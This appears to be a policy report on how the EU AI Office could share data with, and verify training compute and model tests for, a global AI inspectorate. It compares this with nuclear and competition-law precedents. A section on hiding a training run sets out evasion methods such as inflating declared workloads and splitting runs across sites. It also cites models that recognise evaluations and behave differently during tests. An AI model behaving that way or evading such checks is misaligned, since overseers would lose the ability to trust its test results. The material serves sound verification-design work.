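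Some leaks about Iran came from national governments and may never have involved safeguards data. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes how national officials gave the Associated Press a document about alleged weapons work. Iran's ambassador used the episode to argue that Western countries wanted to turn inspections into intelligence gathering.

These incidents all concern a single country under unusual suspicion, so they don't show how well the IAEA protects ordinary commercial secrets. None of them involved a company's design reaching a competitor, which is probably what an AI developer would fear most. But they suggest that a global AI inspectorate should be careful about what it gives its board, especially if some of the governments on the board have developers of their own.

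### Professional secrecy in the EU

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, forbids EU officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, their business relations and their costs. This duty continues after officials leave their jobs.

A breach of confidentiality can make the Commission liable for damages and do even greater harm to the person it exposes. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of illegal practices by his employer. The Commission later handed the company copies of documents that allowed it to identify him. The Swiss authorities arrested Adams, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage he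 had suffered.

Companies can also go to court before their secrets leave the Commission. In a 1986 case brought by the chemical company AKZO, the Court held that the Commission must hear a company's objections and give it time to challenge the decision before disclosing its business secrets to a complainant. If the same rule applied to transfers to an AI inspectorate, each disputed transfer could take months.

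The limits on using the data for a different purpose are not absolute. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national competition authorities couldn't use information the Commission had collected for its own cases as evidence. But the Court also said they didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could take the information into account when deciding whether to open an investigation. A global inspectorate might similarly use information from the AI Office to decide where to look, then gather evidence under its own powers.

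Article 84 of the Digital Services Act also imposes a duty of secrecy on the Commission, national authorities, and outside auditors and experts, but it allows the exchanges of information that the Act provides for. Those exchanges are between regulators within Europe, and the Act doesn't mention a global inspectorate.

Article 78 of the AI Act covers what developers give the AI Office. Its aims include protecting trade secrets, intellectual property and national security, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to an authority. Publication lets competitors copy a product, whereas officials who receive a secret have a legal duty to keep it. A developer's good reasons for not publishing its training methods are therefore much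 weaker reasons for withholding them from an inspectorate with strict secrecy rules. Still, the leaks from Vienna show that confidential disclosure carries some of the risk of publication.

Article 78(5) concerns transfers outside the EU. The official text still needs to be checked to confirm whether the article covers international bodies or only the regulators of other countries. If it covers only regulators, the EU would need a new legal basis for sending data to a global inspectorate. If it also covers international bodies, the Office might be able to share some data, but inspectors couldn't plan their work around reports the Office could withhold. In either case, a global agreement should include its own rule requiring the transfer.

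The EU could create such a rule by joining the agreement. Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws such as the AI Act, but not over the EU's founding treaties or its charter of fundamental rights. The Court can check whether a planned agreement complies with the founding treaties and the charter before the EU concludes it. In 2017 it rejected a planned agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada, partly because Canada could have passed the data on to other governments too freely. Personal data gets stronger protection than company data, but an AI agreement without limits on further disclosure would invite a similar challenge.

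### Sharing evidence in competition cases

Competition authorities have dealt with onward transfer for decades, because the same cartel or merger often affects several countries. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery lists EU cooperation agreements with the United States (1991), Canada (1999), Japan (2003), South Korea (2009) and Switzerland (2014).

The agreements made before the Swiss one exclude confidential information. The Commission can give the other authority a document obtained through a formal investigation only if the company that supplied it signs a waiver. The proposal for the Swiss agreement, published by the Council of the European Union, calls this the "major deficiency" of such agreements, especially in cartel cases. Merging companies often sign waivers because they want every authority to approve the deal quickly, but a cartel member has little reason to help a second authority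 fine it.

The Swiss agreement was the first to let the EU exchange evidence with another country's authority in this way, as the European Commission's *Competition* (2014) announced when it took effect. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing of an Agreement* (2012), a late draft, distinguishes between talking about information and handing it over. Officials may discuss anything they need for their cooperation. To transmit documents without the company's consent, they must meet several conditions:

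- Both authorities are investigating the same or related conduct.
- The receiving authority has asked in writing and described its case.
- It uses the documents only for the purpose in its request, and never to punish individuals.

The authority that holds the documents can still refuse to share them. The recipient must oppose outsiders' requests for disclosure and report any accidental leak at once. The Commission can pass on Swiss information in limited cases, for example to EU national authorities when it needs to show them important documents before a decision, according to the European Parliament's *EU/Switzerland Agreement*.

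If a company confesses to taking part in a cartel in return for a lower fine, its documents stay out of the exchange unless it agrees to share them, because otherwise fewer companies would confess. The drafters of an AI agreement would face a similar choice about incident reports. If every report automatically went to an international inspectorate, developers might define "incident" more narrowly. But the inspectorate would want to know if a model had escaped from a test.

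Switzerland's *Federal Act of 6 October 1995 on Cartels* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1995) adds the condition that the Swiss authority may send business secrets abroad without consent only if the conduct would also be illegal in Switzerland. This makes sense for cartels, which are illegal in both places. A similar rule would be a serious obstacle for AI, because the AI Act doesn't limit how much compute a developer may use. A training run could break a global limit while being legal under the AI Act, and the rule would then stop the regulator from passing on secret evidence of the violation without the company's consent.

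The requirement that both authorities be investigating the same conduct is equally unsuitable, because it is meant for cases that start with a suspicion, and a global inspectorate would need regular reports from companies that nobody suspected. The inspectorate could borrow the Swiss agreement's rules for protecting data after a transfer, but it would need different rules for when the transfer should happen.

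### Sharing reports on medicine factories

Medicines regulators exchange reports more routinely. Since November 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EU authorities have been able to rely on each other's factory inspections, so a Spanish plant that exports pills to America doesn't need a visit from both. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate before relying on its work. It had approved eight by November 2017 and approved the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019.

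The exchange required a separate confidentiality commitment. A 2012 US law had allowed the FDA to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign regulators it trusted. In August 2017 the Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the FDA signed the commitment, and the FDA no longer needed a company's consent each time it sent its European partners an inspection report containing such secrets.

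This is closer to what a global AI inspectorate would need, because regulators can share reports even when no one suspects wrongdoing. But they share them to avoid a second inspection. When the FDA accepts a Spanish report, it relies on the Spanish inspector's judgment, although it keeps the right to visit the factory itself. The IAEA's safeguards agreements rule out substituting another inspector's judgment for its own in this way.

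The preliminary assessments are still worth copying. A global inspectorate could examine how the AI Office tests models and stores data before relying on its reports, and the Office could examine the inspectorate's security before sending any. These assessments would take time. The FDA needed almost two years after the exchange began to finish assessing the remaining European authorities.

### One training report and four ways to pass it on

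Imagine a global agreement that limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer has given the AI Office a report on one run, which states that:

- the training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- it took place on 10,000 chips in a data center in Sweden;
- tests found the model good at breaking into computers but of little help in making biological weapons.

Each of these items is sensitive for a different reason. A competitor who already knows that the model has 400 billion parameters can use the compute figure to estimate how much text the developer trained it on, since 3.6 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) gives 15 trillion tokens. The data center's location could help someone steal the model or sabotage the site. A summary of the test results is fairly harmless, but the full record might include working instructions for an attack.

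| Route | Compute | Location | Test results | Can the inspectorate reach an independent conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Only about companies that cooperate fully |
| Legal gateway | Passes | Passes | Pass, possibly without dangerous details | Yes, if it can also check the report against other evidence |
| Reading on the Office's premises | Inspector sees it | Inspector sees it | Inspector sees the full record | Yes, if it can return to the file and check it against other evidence |
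| Finding alone | "Below the limit" | "Declared" | "Acceptable" | No |

Consent is the easiest route to set up, because a developer could sign a waiver tomorrow. It also lets the developer choose what the inspectorate learns. A company might release the compute figure and keep the location secret, which would leave inspectors with a number they couldn't test. To test it, they would want to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the run. For chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 104 days, this gives

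10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9 × 10⁶ seconds = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Someone has to count the chips, and whoever does needs to know where they are. The agreement could make consent more useful by treating a refusal as a reason for inspection, but consent would then not be truly voluntary.

A legal gateway is a rule that obliges the Office to send the report, which removes the company's veto. The obvious model is EURATOM's duty to supply information to the IAEA. The inspectorate would receive the same information about every developer, so it could compare reports and notice when one was missing. This route also puts the most company secrets outside the EU, in an organization whose members may include China and the United States. A transferred report is still the developer's account of its own training run, so inspectors also need the right to check it.

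Reading on the Office's premises works best for long documents. An inspector can spend two days with the full test record in Brussels and leave without a copy, much as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive designs. This arrangement hardly protects the compute figure or the data center's address, because both are easy to remember. The Office would also have to keep the file unchanged and let inspectors return to it. If the Office controlled which pages inspectors saw, they would be relying on its selection.

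Under the last route, the Office examines everything and sends only its conclusion that the run complied. This protects secrets best and may need the smallest change in the law, but the inspectorate wouldn't learn how far below the limit the run was. If the estimate were 9.5 × 10²⁵ with an uncertainty of 10%, the run might have broken the limit, and the inspectorate wouldn't know there was any doubt. It could reduce this problem by reading a random sample of reports in full. If one of 20 reports a year were false, a sample of five would have a 25% chance of including it, and the inspectorate would still have to rely on the Office's conclusions for the other 15.

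The routes can be combined, because different items suit different routes. The compute figure and the location should go through a legal gateway, because inspectors can do little without them and reading them locally protects almost nothing. The complete test record could stay in Brussels for inspectors to read, with a short summary going to the inspectorate. The inspectorate's board would normally need only the finding, so leaks by member governments would do less harm. But if inspectors suspected a violation, the board would have to see some of the figures, because few governments would act against a developer or its host country on a finding they couldn't examine.

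## Could the AI Office verify compute and models for a global agreement?

If a developer reports a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips in Sweden, a global inspectorate needs someone to check the report. In Europe the obvious candidate is the AI Office. Nobody has tried such an arrangement, so any judgment of it rests on comparison with EURATOM and ABACC, and on verification methods that are mostly still proposals.

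### What inspectors would need to find out

An agreement on powerful AI could limit training compute, and inspectors would then need to know where the advanced chips are and what companies use them for. If the agreement also banned the release of models that help people make biological weapons, inspectors would need to test what the models can do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the task in more detail than Baker's 2023 study, which compared AI with nuclear arms control. It separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the model came from the training the developer describes and has the properties the rules require. They also have to account for the remaining capacity of known data centers, and look for hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips.

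This resembles the difference between ordinary nuclear accounting and the search for undeclared activity under the Additional Protocol. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small companies. They also warn that proving a developer kept to a limit on operations doesn't show that its model is safe. Somebody still has to choose a limit that reduces the danger.

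### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues add methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, with random audits to check that the chips are where their owners say they are.

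| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and audits | Where chips are | Proposal | Misses unregistered chips |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rents chips, and for how long | Usable now | Doesn't cover a developer's own data center |
| Power meters | How hard a site is working | Usable now for rough estimates | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
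| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether chips did only the declared work | Needs research | Both sides have to trust the device |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations took place | Needs research | Years away from wide use |
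| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any kind of violation | Usable now | Accomplices may keep quiet or lie |
| Tests of the model | What it can do | In use | The model may behave differently during a test |

Some of the usable methods are less reliable than their accuracy figures suggest. Software has identified AI training correctly in 95% of cases, across ten kinds of model. If it is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and inspectors apply it to 1,000 large computing jobs that include 20 secret training runs, it will flag 19 of the secret runs and 49 other jobs. Nearly three quarters of the alarms will then be false. That is acceptable if an inspector can follow up each alarm with a visit, but an alarm alone is too weak a basis for accusing a government.

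Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them. If work had started in earnest in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Current Nvidia chips count operations, but engineers built those counters to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them. Ansari thinks governments should ask for hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

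Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent layers of verification could eventually each provide good evidence, but they expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. The AI Office could not count on this substitute, because it has no right to enter a data center to investigate a model.

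### Hiding a training run in a large data center

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run for 90 days at 40% utilization, which means that they achieve 40% of that maximum. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The operator declares all of this and secretly trains another model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The secret run adds only about 3% to the total. To fit it in, the chips have to run at 41.3% instead of the declared 40%.

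Nuclear inspectors look for similarly small shares. In the imaginary fuel plant with 510 kg of plutonium on its books, a significant quantity (8 kg) is 1.6% of the stock. But the plutonium is still there, so an inspector who doubts the books can weigh it again. Inspectors can only estimate last month's computing from electricity use, operating records and what they know about the chips.

A gap of 1.3 points would be three standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.4 points. It's unclear whether anyone can achieve that precision. Utilization depends on the model, the software and how often machines fail, and Baker and colleagues list predicting it as an unsolved research problem. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would give a false alarm.

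The operator could also hide the run in other ways, some of them easier to catch:

- It could reserve about 3,200 chips for the whole 90 days and say they were broken. Inspectors could put seals on the idle machines or check whether they draw power.
- It could use every chip for just under three days and report an outage. The electricity records would contradict this.
- It could exaggerate the declared work, so that a job that needed 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP appears in the accounts as 3.1 × 10²⁶. The total would then balance, as it does when a fuel plant falsifies a shipping record.

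Inspectors could expose the exaggeration by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared training on computers they trust and checking whether the results and the amount of work match. Baker and colleagues include this method but note that researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool it.

Larger violations are much easier to find. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same data center would raise utilization by 13 points. To hide it, the operator might spread the run over ten such data centers, adding 1.3 points at each. If the standard deviation at each site were one point, no single gap would stand out. But the ten gaps would add up to 13 points, while the standard deviation of their sum would be only √10, or 3.2 points, so the total would be about four standard deviations from zero.

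That is a good argument for a body that sees the accounts of many sites, as EURATOM does for plutonium. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they wouldn't be if inspectors misjudged the same type of chip everywhere. The argument also requires all ten data centers to be somewhere the body can see.

### The AI Office beside EURATOM and ABACC

| Condition | EURATOM | ABACC | AI Office |
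|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over operators | Strong, with sanctions | Indirect, through two governments | Strong over developers that sell in the EU, none over other developers |
| Access to sites | Strong | Strong at declared plants | Weak |
| Something measurable | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Technical skill | Strong | Strong, though inspectors serve part-time | Partial |
| Independent conclusions for the global body | Strong, because the IAEA can check the work | Strong, for the same reason | Untested |
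| Trust by outsiders | Partial, and dependent on the IAEA | Partial, and dependent on the IAEA | Weak |

The Office's greatest strength is its authority over developers, who risk large fines if they refuse its requests. But an agreement on compute also needs authority over the companies that own data centers and rent out chips. The AI Act's duties for models fall on the developer, so the Office would have to ask developers about machines that other companies own.

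The AI Office has weak access to sites because its limited power of entry doesn't cover models. It would need a new law to count chips or seal server racks.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. There is no comparable instrument for finding a dangerous ability in a model. The argument is much weaker for chips and electricity, which are as physical as a missile, so "partial" seems fair.

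The Office has only some of the technical skills it would need, because its small evaluation team knows more about models than about facilities. Counting chips, reading meters and checking seals are closer to what EURATOM's inspectors already do. Both bodies belong to the Commission, which could share staff, or at least procedures, between them. Even then, the Office would be poor at finding hidden data centers, just as EURATOM is weak at detecting undeclared nuclear activity. The member states' intelligence agencies are the most likely to find hidden data centers.

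The Office's ability to support independent conclusions is untested because it has never had a global partner. The work would be easier to share than nuclear inspection in one respect, because two teams testing identical copies of a model don't interrupt production the way two teams in a fuel plant do. But no law yet obliges the Office to share its evidence with a global inspectorate.

Outsiders have little trust in the AI Office. Foreign developers cooperate with it because they want to sell in Europe, but their governments have much less reason to accept its findings on whether a rival is complying with a treaty.

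### Models sold in Europe and trained elsewhere

EURATOM's authority depends on the presence of nuclear material, so its inspectors can check plutonium at any civilian plant in the EU, whoever buys the fuel. The AI Office's authority depends on a model being placed on the EU market, which would leave gaps in a global agreement on compute.

| | Developer sells the model in the EU | Developer doesn't sell it in the EU |
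|---|---|---|
| Training in the EU | Office can demand the model and records but can't enter the data center | AI Act doesn't cover the model |
| Training elsewhere | Office can demand the model and records, but only the host country can admit inspectors | EU has no authority |

How much this matters depends on how much of the world's AI computing is in Europe. In a 2025 dataset, the research group Epoch AI found about 75% of the performance of large AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China. That left roughly 10% for the EU, Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else, so the EU's share was well below 10%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and companies have built many since, so the figure is only a rough guide to the end of 2026. Still, Europe's capacity would have had to grow several times faster than that of the United States to gain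 a large share.

The Office can therefore reach most of the leading models but few of the chips that trained them. An inspectorate limited to EU territory could count every chip there and still miss most large training runs.

Even within Europe, the Commission knows fairly little about the chips, but a European database should include every civilian site that could train a large model. Since 2024, EU energy rules have required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to this database every year. An advanced chip and its share of the server use roughly a kilowatt, so about 500 chips reach the threshold.

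Under the rules as adopted in 2024, operators must report each site's location, size, electricity and water use, and some measures of server and storage capacity. They don't have to report how many AI chips it has, who rents them or what the customers compute. The Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

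An inspector with access to this database would know where to look but not what to expect there. A yearly electricity figure can't reveal a 1.3-point change in utilization over 90 days. Adding the number and type of AI chips to the form would be an easy improvement and would give Europe something like an opening stock. The United States may collect this information first. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that American lawmakers are negotiating a requirement for closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. If it passes, the US government could know more than the EU about the Nvidia chips in Europe.

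### How two inspectorates could test one model

Testing models suits the Office better than counting compute. Imagine that an American company wants to sell a new model in Europe, and a global agreement requires tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Office and the inspectorate could divide the work much as EURATOM and the IAEA did under the New Partnership Approach:

| Step | AI Office | Global inspectorate |
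|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | Calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights | Calculates its own from the same copy |
| Choose the tests | Proposes the main set | Agrees to it and prepares secret tests |
| Run the tests | Runs the main set | Repeats a random sample and runs its secret tests |
| Judge the results | Decides under the AI Act | Decides under the agreement |
| Check after release | Confirms that the company is selling the same model | Repeats some of the checks |

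The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Like a seal, it shows whether the company has swapped or retrained the model since the tests.

The repeated sample shows whether the inspectorate can rely on the rest of the Office's results. Suppose the Office gives the model 400 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 12%. The inspectorate repeats 100 of those tasks, chosen at random. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points in the sample's score. If the model solves 15% this time, the results agree well enough. If it solves 25%, the gap is four standard deviations, and someone has made a mistake or changed the conditions.

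If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, repeating the test would mislead both teams. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. The inspectorate's secret tests offer some protection, especially if they look like ordinary work, and so does the Commission's power to stop the developer from logging what evaluators do.

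A joint test also couldn't show how much compute the developer used. For an American model, someone would still have to inspect the American data center.

### Who would accept tests from Brussels?

The EU promotes the industry that the Office supervises. If the Office tested a model by the French developer Mistral, outsiders could call this self-inspection, as critics did with EURATOM. If it tested American or Chinese models, they could suspect the EU of looking for faults to help a European competitor or gain leverage in a trade dispute. Having a global inspectorate repeat some tests is a reasonable answer to both complaints, but only for governments that accept the inspectorate.

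The United States currently rejects the idea. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) China is more willing to talk about safety but doesn't want to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development first, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Another Chinese expert, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation.

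If the United States and China stayed out, inspectors in the remaining countries would have access to only about a tenth of the computing in the 2025 dataset, and the AI Office could not make up for that. The Office could still test American and Chinese models on sale in Europe, because companies may accept testing as a condition of doing business there even if their governments would refuse it in a treaty. This would work until the American government retaliated, for instance with tariffs.

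Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release by agreement with the companies. Developers could reasonably object to repeated testing, since each extra tester needs engineers' time and adds another place from which secrets can leak. But a second team may find an ability that the first one missed, so some duplication is more useful here than in weighing plutonium. The testers could share the routine tests and search separately for unexpected abilities.

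### A network of national institutes

Belfield instead proposes building a global agency out of existing bodies. In 2024 he described an international network of government AI safety institutes that included the American and British institutes and the AI Office. Its members would first run joint tests and agree on safeguards. An International AI Agency would later monitor whether each country's regulator enforced those safeguards, and finally try out data center inspections.

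The global agency would mostly check regulators instead of companies, much as the US Food and Drug Administration assessed each European inspectorate before accepting its reports. The AI Office would suit this arrangement because it has legal powers that some institutes lack, such as Britain's, which depends on companies' consent.

Belfield proposes enforcing the scheme by denying advanced chips to countries whose regulators the agency hasn't certified. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. This gives the scheme leverage, but less as other countries learn to make chips. Denying chips is also poorly suited to winning over China, which already faces American chip controls and was not in the network Belfield described. A network of friendly institutes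 could agree on good tests and still leave out the country its members worry about most.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. They would have the same access as employees and check whether the company follows safety rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He models this on bank supervision, in which officials work beside the bank's staff. Amodei first called for slowing the improvement of AI in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and set out principles for American legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

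He would also let the government halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei attributes the delay to a need for stronger safeguards, not to an incident.

Embedded evaluators could close much of the gap in the accounting example. Someone who attends planning meetings and sees which chips each team has may well notice an unexplained 3%, even if no meter can measure it reliably.

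They would be less useful for finding hidden sites, because an evaluator in a company's main office sees only what its staff discuss there. An evaluator who works with the same people for years may also become too sympathetic to them, which is one reason the European Central Bank moves the leaders of its supervisory teams to another bank after a few years.

For a global agreement, the hardest question is who would employ the evaluators. Amodei is proposing an American law, and China wouldn't accept American evaluators' reports about American companies as proof. Evaluators from a global inspectorate would be more convincing, but they would see far more secrets than an IAEA inspector who checks a few agreed points in a plant. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's second essay but didn't say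 what role governments should play. Critics of Anthropic say it wants rules that would protect it from competitors, and that complaint would be harder to answer if the company chose its own evaluators.

### Mutual inspection by the United States and China

ABACC's example suggests that the two main rivals, the United States and China, could inspect each other without involving the AI Office. Engineers from each country would have every reason to notice a hidden training run in the other.

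A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes fairly close to this. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and a new agency would give both of them declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, so neither would have to trust the other's analysts or the agency's conclusions. The draft also provides for short-notice inspections, based on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and for whistleblower protection, including asylum.

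This differs from ABACC, where Argentines and Brazilians share one secretariat and write reports for both countries. Two separate efforts are better suited to rivals that trust each other less, but the two sides could look at the same data and disagree, whereas ABACC's inspectors have to settle on one set of figures.

Protecting secrets would be harder in data centers than at South America's enrichment plants. A Chinese inspector in an American data center could learn about chip layouts, cooling and software that the United States restricts or companies guard.

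Rivals have solved such problems before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a joint experiment in 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions so that they could verify a treaty signed 14 years earlier. An equivalent for AI would be a small data center where engineers from two rival countries try to hide training runs from each other and detect the other side's. This test would also produce the error rates that nobody has published.

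Other countries would gain less from mutual inspection between the United States and China, because the two could go easy on each other. Argentina and Brazil addressed the same worry by bringing in the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that would start with negotiations between the United States and China and lead to a United Nations agency by 2028. In such a system, the AI Office could supply evidence about models sold in Europe and, with new powers, about European data centers.

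### The talks in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about inspecting each other. They made one narrow commitment earlier, in November 2024, when their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

The current AI talks between the US and China began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive. Later that month, after a meeting between the two presidents, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026),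 while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

An incident channel is useful, but it works only if the country with the problem decides to use it, whereas routine nuclear inspections take place whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of talks was due on 27 November.

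In between, US-China relations over chips got worse. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

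Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Argentina and Brazil took six years to get from their first joint working group to a treaty on inspections, and their presidents toured each other's nuclear plants along the way. The United States and China are still at the working-group stage. If they exchange testing methods, each side's experts will at least learn how the other decides whether a model is dangerous, but nothing the two countries have announced would let an inspector into a data center. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness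 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.
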